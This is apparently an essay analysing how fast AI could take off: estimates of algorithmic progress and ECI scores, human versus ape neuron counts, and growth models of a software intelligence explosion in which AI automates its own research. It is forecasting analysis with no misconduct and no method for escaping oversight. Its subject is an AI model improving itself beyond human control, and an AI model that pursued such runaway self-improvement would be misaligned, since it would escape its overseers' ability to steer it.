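Better data may be as important as better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though the two networks are not very different. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and practice material written by other AI models. Epoch AI thinks improvements in data also explain recent progress better than scale does, since models improved in 2025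 without much growth in training compute. Gains from data might not need larger training runs, although nobody has tested this well.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress comes from failing to distinguish between matching an existing model and building the best one in the world. Only a company that is catching up has a better model to learn from.

Distillation is the clearest example. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with little training compute. DistilBERT, an early case described by Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the developer needed the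 large model to make the small one, and distillation does not give the developer a way to build something better than the large model for the same money.

Synthetic data written by a stronger model has a similar effect. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on synthetic text, and in Mertens and colleagues' data, Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers. DeepSeek's models got only 2.3 times as much.

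The same study shows a large gap between catching up with existing models and advancing the frontier. The compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Methods shared across the whole field improved only 7.5-fold, and at the frontier they contributed about a quarter as much as extra compute did.

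Estimates can also be too low. Pre-training studies leave out reinforcement learning and distillation, which is why a commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress* thought catch-up progress was faster than threefold a year.

Estimates based on only a few models are very noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. Companies also choose training data to suit popular benchmarks, which lets a model reach a given score with less compute but doesn't improve its other work as much.

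Progress at the frontier matters more for takeoff than catch-up does, because a runaway would require AI to build systems better than any that exist. The catch-up figures of 16- to 60-fold a year are therefore probably too high for this purpose, and figures from pre-training alone are probably too low. About 3- to 10-fold a year is a reasonable range for the frontier, but the evidence does not rule out a rate well outside it.

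### The recent trend

Despite the break in pre-training, the best models have improved faster since late 2024. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 among models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year from the first reasoning models onwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures for a change of pace, including the ECI and the log of METR's time horizon, and found one in the ECI and some of the others.

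Time horizons show a similar change. In the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, they doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023. The faster pace almost exactly matches a gain of 14 ECI points a year under Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 points in November 2026, according to Globaïa, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with 174 at the top of its 90 per cent prediction interval. The model was therefore about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the difference may come from the index itself, which Epoch AI recalculates as new results arrive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 in September and 169 in November. A single model is also weak evidence that the whole industry has sped up again, and whether progress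 has sped up inside Anthropic is a separate question.

Growth in training compute cannot explain the jump from 6 ECI points a year to 14. Suppose effective compute grew 15-fold a year before reasoning models, with fivefold growth from hardware and threefold from algorithms. If each point still required the same multiple of effective compute, gaining 14 points a year would take about 550-fold annual growth. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time probably gave models abilities that the old relationship between training compute and ECI did not account for.

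### What ten times the compute buys

The records above allow several estimates of how many ECI points a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Each is imprecise and depends on an assumption.

Model families give the most direct evidence of how scores rise with compute, because methods stay nearly the same within a family. If a developer trains every size on the same amount of data, compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. On that assumption, the Llama 2 models gained 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models gained 13, and the Llama 3.1 models gained 8. The small models' scores are very uncertain; the 90 per cent range for the smallest Llama 3.1 model is 104 to 121.

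Returns were also lower at the top of the Llama 3.1 family. Going from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion added 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion added fewer than 5. This could mean the cost ratio rises. But training every size on the same text gives the smallest models far more data than is efficient, which wastes some of their compute. After correcting for this, Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons followed a straighter line.

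Their exponent gives a second way to estimate the ECI gain from ten times the effective compute. That much compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. At Epoch AI's 5 ECI points per doubling, the gain is 7.5 points.

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 suggests a lower figure. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher, with about ten times the physical compute and two years of better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3- to 10-fold a year, effective compute grew about 90- to 900-fold, so each tenfold increase added 4 to 6 points.

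*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows 10-fold a year. At that rate, the recent trend of 14 points a year is also 14 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply that by 2 to 50, Epoch AI's range, the gain is between 6 and 14 points per tenfold increase.

| Basis | Main assumption | ECI points per tenfold increase |
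|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Same data for every size | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 to 32 billion | Same data for every size | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion | Same data for every size | 8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues' exponent | 5 points per doubling of the time horizon | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Algorithms improve 3- to 10-fold a year | 4 to 6 |
| Best models since September 2024 | Algorithms improve 2- to 50-fold a year | 6 to 14 |

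The last row is partly circular, because some estimates of algorithmic progress use the same benchmark scores. It also counts gains from longer reasoning at run time as gains from training compute, so the true figure for training alone may be lower.

The table suggests roughly 5 to 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a step of 10 points, somewhat less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would take between about 5 and 100 times as much effective compute, and doubling the time horizon would take between about 2 and 10 times as much. The range for these ratios is wide because the companies publish so little. Whether the ratio is constant is a separate question, which the nearly straight line in ECI since 2024 doesn't settle. A constant ratio would produce that line if effective compute grew at a steady rate, but so would a rising ratio if algorithms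 were improving faster each year.

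## Brains: large differences in ability from small differences in size

Games, controlled experiments and released models all suggest that each step up in ability takes several times the compute of the step before. Brains are the best evidence against this. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have developed writing and mathematics and landed on the Moon. Tripling a language model's effective compute does much less. At the rates estimated for released models, it adds about 2 to 7 ECI points, less than the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

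### Counting neurons

The human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons, according to results reviewed in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). The figure comes from a newer method, in which researchers break brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and count the neurons in samples of it. For years, textbooks had given a figure of 100 billion without citing any count. Of the 86 billion, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and language depend.

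The usual figure of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain is a prediction from brain size, given in Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) reports a direct count of 3.7 billion neurons in one half of one animal's cortex, which implies about 7.4 billion in both halves.

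| Species | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (predicted) | 7.4 billion (one animal) |
| Gorilla | 33 billion (predicted) | 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | Under 6 billion |

Humans therefore have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain and 2.2 times as many in the cortex. The human figure is based on very few brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) found only two studies, one of four men and one of five women, and calculated that the true averages could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons for men and 61 to 73 billion for women. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the standard figure. Across Goriely's whole range, the whole-brain ratio of human neurons to the number predicted for chimpanzees stays between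 2.2 and 3.5.

The elephant shows why it matters which neurons are counted. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that an elephant brain had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but that 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. For the cortex of a pilot whale, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* cites an estimate of over 37 billion neurons from one method and a prediction of about 3 billion based on another. If the higher figure is right, the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to ability across species.

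Neuron count is also only a proxy for compute, but other measures give similar ratios. The limited evidence on synapses, the connections between neurons, suggests that their number is proportional to brain size, and a human brain, at 1.5 kilograms, is nearly four times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons in every species measured, which comes to about 25 watts for a human and 8 for a chimpanzee. By these measures, a human brain uses three or four times as much compute as a chimpanzee's. If humans also spend twice as long learning before adulthood, they still use only six to eight times as much compute to learn.

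Herculano-Houzel also points out that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. Most people would judge the second gain in ability to be much larger. If so, each equal step up in ability takes a smaller proportional increase in neurons than the one before. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might jump at some threshold. But nobody has a scale of ability that covers baboons, gorillas and humans.

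### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky cites brain evolution as evidence against the claim that linear gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. The evolution from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with an ape-sized brain, to modern humans did not require brains to become a hundred times as large. Estimates from fossil skulls in Herculano-Houzel's chapter support this, with 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and another late species.

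The brain uses a fifth to a quarter of the body's energy, so a mutation that made thinking more efficient would have allowed a smaller brain to do the same work on less food. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have favoured that smaller brain, but brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better neural "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as people can end up spending more on light when it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it.

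Yudkowsky also points out that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this comparison is heavily oversimplified. Natural selection has no foresight and worked the same way throughout. If it could keep producing smarter minds at a steady pace, minds that could redesign themselves should improve faster and faster.

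These arguments count against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes many times more physical hardware. They are much weaker evidence about effective compute, because Yudkowsky also holds that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. The size of an organ can evolve quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. If better design made each neuron 30 times as effective, then having three times as many neurons would have raised effective compute about 90-fold, and the log rule could still hold.

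The cell counts give some support to the opposite view, that size explains most of the difference in ability. A human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected of a primate brain that large. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that the prefrontal region, important for planning, holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes the same cortical layers and similar proportions of cell types across the great apes, although humans have more distinct cortical areas. If a human brain is just an enlarged ape brain, the cost ratio near the human level was low. But brains with the same numbers of cells can be wired very differently, and nobody can test what a chimpanzee brain enlarged to human size would do.

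### Culture, selection and thresholds

The Moon landing is a poor measure of what a single brain can do, since it took thousands of people and centuries of accumulated science. Neanderthals probably had about as many neurons as we do, and people with modern brains lived without farming or writing for most of their history. Most of what separates us from those early people is knowledge that people passed on.

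In Yudkowsky's account of this objection, humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can share what they learn. If the first small amount of sharing matters much more than any later improvement, the human leap was a one-time gain, and we should not expect a larger or better-designed mind to bring another. One answer is that culture itself depends on the brain, and chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could pass skills directly to each other. Another is that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, even though it only improved on existing ways of sharing knowledge.

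Both answers are fair, but language models complicate the analogy. They learn from text that humans wrote, so they begin with much of what culture gave our species. Tripling a model's compute can't provide that gain again. Machines might get a new gain of the same kind from copying whole skills exactly, as Yudkowsky suggests, but the history of brains doesn't show how large it would be.

Chimpanzees were also never selected for science or for building up technology, so the gap between the species on those tasks may come partly from what each was selected for. If so, the gap overstates how much three times the hardware would help a system already trained on the task. AI developers already train their models heavily on mathematics and programming. But our ancestors weren't selected for algebra or chess either. The abilities they were selected for turned out to be useful far outside the problems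 they faced, which is hard to explain if every skill has to be selected for separately.

A related objection is that humans crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand nearly anything given time. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from culture, since many people never learn linear algebra, and he doubts that such a young species has already passed every important threshold. His argument is a good reason not to assume that the human level is a ceiling, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute separates us from the next threshold, or whether there is one.

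Human brains stopped evolving to be larger. Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains, which could mean that extra size stopped adding much ability, or that extra ability stopped leading to many more surviving children. Difficult births and the supply of food may also have limited brain size. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the 60 billion neurons humans added to an ape-sized brain need 360 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors may have been able to get only once they cooked their food. Neither of these limits applies to data centres, so the end of brain growth is weak evidence about returns to compute in machines.

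The human brain shows that a learning system can reach human ability on 25 watts, with only a few times the hardware of an ape's brain. This puts an upper bound on the hardware that the best possible design would need, but not on the resources needed to find that design. Natural selection tried out variations on countless animals over millions of years, and the 25 watts don't include the energy used in that search. AI companies need compute for their own search, both for experiments and for training.

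### Differences among people

Comparing people with each other removes some of these problems, because they belong to one species and share much of the same culture. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, and the most extreme ways of analysing the data gave 0.10 and 0.37. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points higher.

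Even that small difference may not come from brain size. Childhood nutrition could affect both brain volume and test scores, and Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation between the two within families. A larger brain may not have more neurons. Among the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the second-lightest had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest.

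At the earlier estimate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of effective compute, the range from IQ 55 to IQ 145 would span about two orders of magnitude. Brain size varies far less than that. If one standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain volume, people three standard deviations above the average have brains less than twice as large as people three below it. At the same rate, that difference would account for about 13 of the 90 IQ points. The measured correlation between brain size and IQ would give about 22 points if it were entirely causal. Cortical neuron counts vary somewhat more. The three studies collected in *The uniqueness of the human brain* each found a two- to two-and-a-half-fold range, which would account for at most 20 points. A brain ten times the average size would weigh 15 kilograms and use about 5,000 kilocalories a day.

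So either some people's brains get far more out of each neuron than others do, or the exchange rate between IQ and compute does not apply to people, which is quite possible given how rough the rate is. If some brains do get more out of each neuron, then better wiring or better learning can substitute for many times more hardware, which would leave a lot of room for improvement through software. Perhaps, too, only a small share of the brain does abstract reasoning, and the size of that share varies more between people than the size of the whole brain. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific output was many times that of an average person, though his brain was apparently less than twice as large.

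The economist Robin Hanson, who has long opposed Yudkowsky in this debate, offered another explanation in November 2026. He bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks for learning. If so, they use much the same inherited methods as everyone else, only faster and more reliably. The weak correlation between intelligence and brain volume doesn't refute this, because better neurons need not take up more space, but Hanson gives no measurements to support it.

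If Hanson is right, AI developers are unlikely to find one insight that makes a system better at everything. An AI that improved itself far beyond human level in mathematics and programming would not learn most other jobs much faster, and Hanson thinks it would still take decades to spread through the economy. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming, so a feedback loop of self-improvement could run on those two skills alone for some time, until progress came to depend on something else.

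## Growth models: when exponential cost still allows a fast takeoff

Levels of AI can arrive faster and faster even if each one takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. This happens if AI speeds up its own improvement by enough. Economists often describe feedback of this kind with the equation

rate of change of E = k × E^p

Here E is effective compute, k is a constant that sets the starting pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, doubling E doubles the effective compute added each month, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Doubling E multiplies the monthly addition by about 2.3 if p is 1.2, and by about 1.7 if p is 0.8.

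Let the level be the base-10 log of E, so that each level is a tenfold increase in effective compute. Each level then requires adding ten times as much effective compute as the previous one. But at each point in a level, E is also ten times as large as at the same point in the previous level, so effective compute is added 10^p times as fast. Each level therefore takes 10 ÷ 10^p, or 10^(1 − p), times as long as the last. The table shows the result if the first level takes 12 months.

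| Growth exponent p | Months for each of five levels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 7.6, 4.8, 3.0, 1.9 | 29 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 12, 19, 30, 48, 76 | 185 months |

The cost ratio is 10 in every row, so exponential cost is compatible with a takeoff that speeds up, keeps a steady pace or stalls. When p is 1.2, the equation implies that infinitely many levels follow within about three months of the fifth. No real system would do that, but one could pass several levels before the equation stopped describing it.

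A rising cost ratio need not prevent the acceleration either. Suppose that four successive levels require 10, 20, 40 and 80 times as much effective compute as the level before. If p is 1.2, they take 12, 9.2, 5.9 and 3.1 months to reach. If p is 1, each level takes longer than the last, as in the earlier example of a rising ratio.

### Where the growth exponent comes from

Recent models of AI takeoff mostly build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in general. For AI software, it is

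rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same researchers improve them at a percentage rate about 30 per cent lower than before.

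With a constant number of human researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential. The feedback starts when AI does the research. A company with enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 on the same chips once its algorithms are twice as efficient. Research labour is then physical compute C multiplied by efficiency A, and as Ord shows, putting C × A in place of L gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

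If the hardware stays fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to A, so p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra AI researchers from each improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

Most of the debate uses a different number, the returns to software research, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and in this model it equals λ ÷ β. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, a fully automated research effort on a fixed stock of compute has a vertical asymptote if and only if r is greater than 1. So r and p cross their thresholds together, but otherwise they can be far apart, because

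p = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 2, p is 1.3 when λ is 0.6 but only 1.05 when λ is 0.1. However large r is, p stays below 1 + λ. A high estimate of r therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but not that the acceleration would be sharp.

An r below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, but progress can still become much faster if companies keep adding chips. In the same model, the growth rate of effective compute eventually settles at the growth rate of physical compute divided by 1 − r. If hardware quadruples every year, it supplies 0.6 levels a year by itself. Automated research would raise the total to 1.2 levels a year with an r of 0.5, and to 3 levels with an r of 0.8.

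Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. The equation may therefore be too conservative, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. Tadepalli, for example, puts growth at about 2.4-fold a year for the staff of the leading AI companies and about 2.5-fold for the efficiency of their models. In natural logs these rates are 0.86 and 0.92, so r is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. By this method, r is above 1 whenever efficiency has grown faster than the workforce, so disagreement over the pace of algorithmic progress leads to disagreement over r.

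Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson brought the question to wide attention with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that such an explosion is plausible. They compared how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research inputs grew, and Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later gave a median of 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for language models and computer vision in 2025. The table follows Tadepalli's comparison.

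| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

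Most of the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill attribute the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much judgement such an estimate requires. They started from 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5, assuming returns will have worsened by 2030, which left 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but a modest change to any of them would move the answer across the threshold.

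The most serious problem is that companies' compute grew along with their staff. If experiments contribute as much to progress as researchers do, and the compute for experiments grew as fast as the workforce, then half of the measured improvement came from compute. With hardware fixed, r would be only half the measured ratio, and Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to about 0.5. Researchers disagree about how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, explains that the shortage could block an explosion if research needs labour and experiments in roughly fixed proportions.

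Even if progress keeps getting harder, the loop stops only if the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the supply of AI labour. In Tadepalli's figures, the workforce more than doubles every year while efficiency keeps improving at about the same rate, so progress per researcher falls by more than half each year. This is strong evidence for the sceptics' point that ideas are getting harder to find, but every model in this section already assumes this, and the same figures give an r slightly above 1.

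### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Full automation could make progress much faster without making it accelerate for long. Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They held compute constant and assumed that labour and experiments contribute equally to progress. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8 with λ at 0.6, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together, these changes make software progress 15 times as fast.

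Surveys of AI researchers implied speedups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The pace of software progress after the jump depends on r. In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where 0.3 is λ multiplied by labour's share of the work. So 0.3 × (1 − 1/r) takes the place of λ − β in the growth exponent. The next table applies this to five tenfold improvements in software, starting with one that takes 12 months.

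| r | Growth exponent p | Time for five tenfold improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 97 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 4 years |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | 2 years and 4 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range. At their median, the feedback saves only one year in five.

Software also has limits, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10²⁸. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before training is as efficient as human learning, give or take a factor of 100. They think better data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, but the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. As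 software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

This assumption strongly affects the result. If r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line to zero, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress starts to slow down. With every parameter at its median, the pace of software progress peaks at only about 17 per cent above its level just after the jump. The first year still brings a little over three years of AI progress at recent rates, but nearly all of the speedup comes from the initial jump.

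Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden found a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years of progress would take place within one year, and about 20 per cent that at least ten years would. These are years of overall progress, and they attribute half of recent progress to software, so three such years require six years' worth of software improvements. At the tenfold annual growth they assume, Aschenbrenner's forecast of five orders of magnitude in a year would be about five years of progress, which lies between these two cases. Davidson and Houlden expect progress 30 times as fast only if the way AI works changes radically.

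Their model also assumes that enough labour can replace any number of experiments. The large initial jump therefore depends on AI researchers getting much more out of a fixed supply of experiments than people do.

### While people still do part of the research

AI will probably take over research gradually, and the loop is weaker until it has done so. If AI supplies a share s of the research labour, and AI and human labour are interchangeable, a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency raises total labour by only s per cent. Progress then accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. With an r of 1.2, AI would have to supply more than five-sixths of the labour.

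This may help to explain Naam's much more pessimistic figure. On Naam's estimate, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its strength today at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. As an estimate of r, that would be lower than any range in the table of estimates. But if r were 1.2 and AI supplied between a twelfth and a sixth of research labour, the loop would have the same strength. That loop would be far too weak to sustain itself today, but it could become self-sustaining with no change in r as AI took over more of the work. Naam's figure rules out a later explosion only if it would still hold once AI did nearly all the research.

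An earlier model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), concentrated on this period of partial automation. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. This stretch of progress comes before the one from human level to far beyond it. Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to automate all the tasks with the methods of 2020, and that better software only reduces that amount.

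The calculation divides a distance by a speed, where the distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible and called the evidence from machine learning and biology weak. Judging by released models, each order of magnitude adds 5 to 15 ECI points, so four would add 20 to 60, compared with the 48 points the best models have gained since GPT-4.

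To estimate the speed of takeoff, Davidson first ignored any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so four orders of magnitude would take 8 years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years. When AI could also automate part of the research and raise spending through economic growth, the estimate fell to 5 years.

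Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions, which brought the median down to about 3 years. One reason is that if little distance remains to full automation, the gap between 20 per cent and 100 per cent automation can't be large. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The transition took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations, less than 1.2 years in a fifth, and less than 7.6 years in four-fifths. Interpolating between these figures gives a probability of about 15 per cent that the transition takes under a year and a little over 60 per cent that it takes under five. Davidson also expected AI to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks within another year.

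Effective compute has since grown faster than this model projected. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. The 2023 calculation without AI's help averaged half an order of magnitude a year. At the recent rate, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in four years even if it never contributed to research. All the results depend on the size of the gap, which is still a guess.

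Tadepalli's model of October 2026 also starts with partial automation, but drops the assumption that AI and human labour are interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than the best researcher alive. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all need doing. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

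Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work almost instantly, but the pace of progress depends on how fast people do the rest. Suppose AI did half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, total research output could rise at most sixfold. If extra work on one task could not make up for too little on another at all, output could at most double. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour never grows.

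Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be greater than 1. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The baseline estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the lengths of 96 METR tasks are representative of research work. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then counts only the growth in time horizons that comes from better algorithms.

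The capability estimate appears to be well above the threshold, but METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and research may contain far more long projects. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling of the horizon would automate only 30 per cent of the remaining work, which alone would reduce the baseline from 3.45 to about 1.4. Assuming that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another would, on its own, reduce it by the same amount. Both changes together would reduce it to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

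In 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Efficiency alone blocked an explosion in 37 per cent of the simulations, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since it had lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of the simulations.

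The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency has been improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli's data also cover mismatched periods, with the staff figures mostly covering the years since late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025.

The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute needed to train new models or run experiments. Either of those needs could prevent an explosion that the model allows. Other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, and if AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency on one task.

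### How long each round of improvement takes

Improvement is continuous in all these models, but in practice a new AI system can't help with research until a company has built it. Ord argues that this makes a vertical asymptote much harder to reach than the equations suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

Even in continuous models, growth can outpace every exponential without an asymptote. Suppose effective compute grows at a rate proportional to E × log E instead of E^p. Ord suggests this could happen if E counts AI researchers and each one learns a little from the others, because each researcher's contribution might then rise with the log of their number. The number of levels gained per year is then proportional to the level already reached, so the level grows exponentially.

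| Growth law | Months for each of five levels | Total | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| E^1.2 | 12, 7.6, 4.8, 3.0, 1.9 | 29 months | After 32.5 months |
| E × log E, starting at level 1 | 12, 7.0, 5.0, 3.9, 3.2 | 31 months | None |

After three levels, the two totals differ by less than two weeks. Yet under the first law, AI would pass every level in less than three years, while under the second it would take four years to climb from level 1 to level 16. Measuring a few levels would not be enough to distinguish the two laws, especially with data as noisy as those on AI progress. Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over a limited range is some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and that an exponent below 1 can't rule one out.

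The results change again when improvement comes in separate rounds. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it stays constant, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so AI can't pass every level by a fixed date, however large the finite gain from each round. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. The gains must also add up without limit, but they need not grow from one round to the next.

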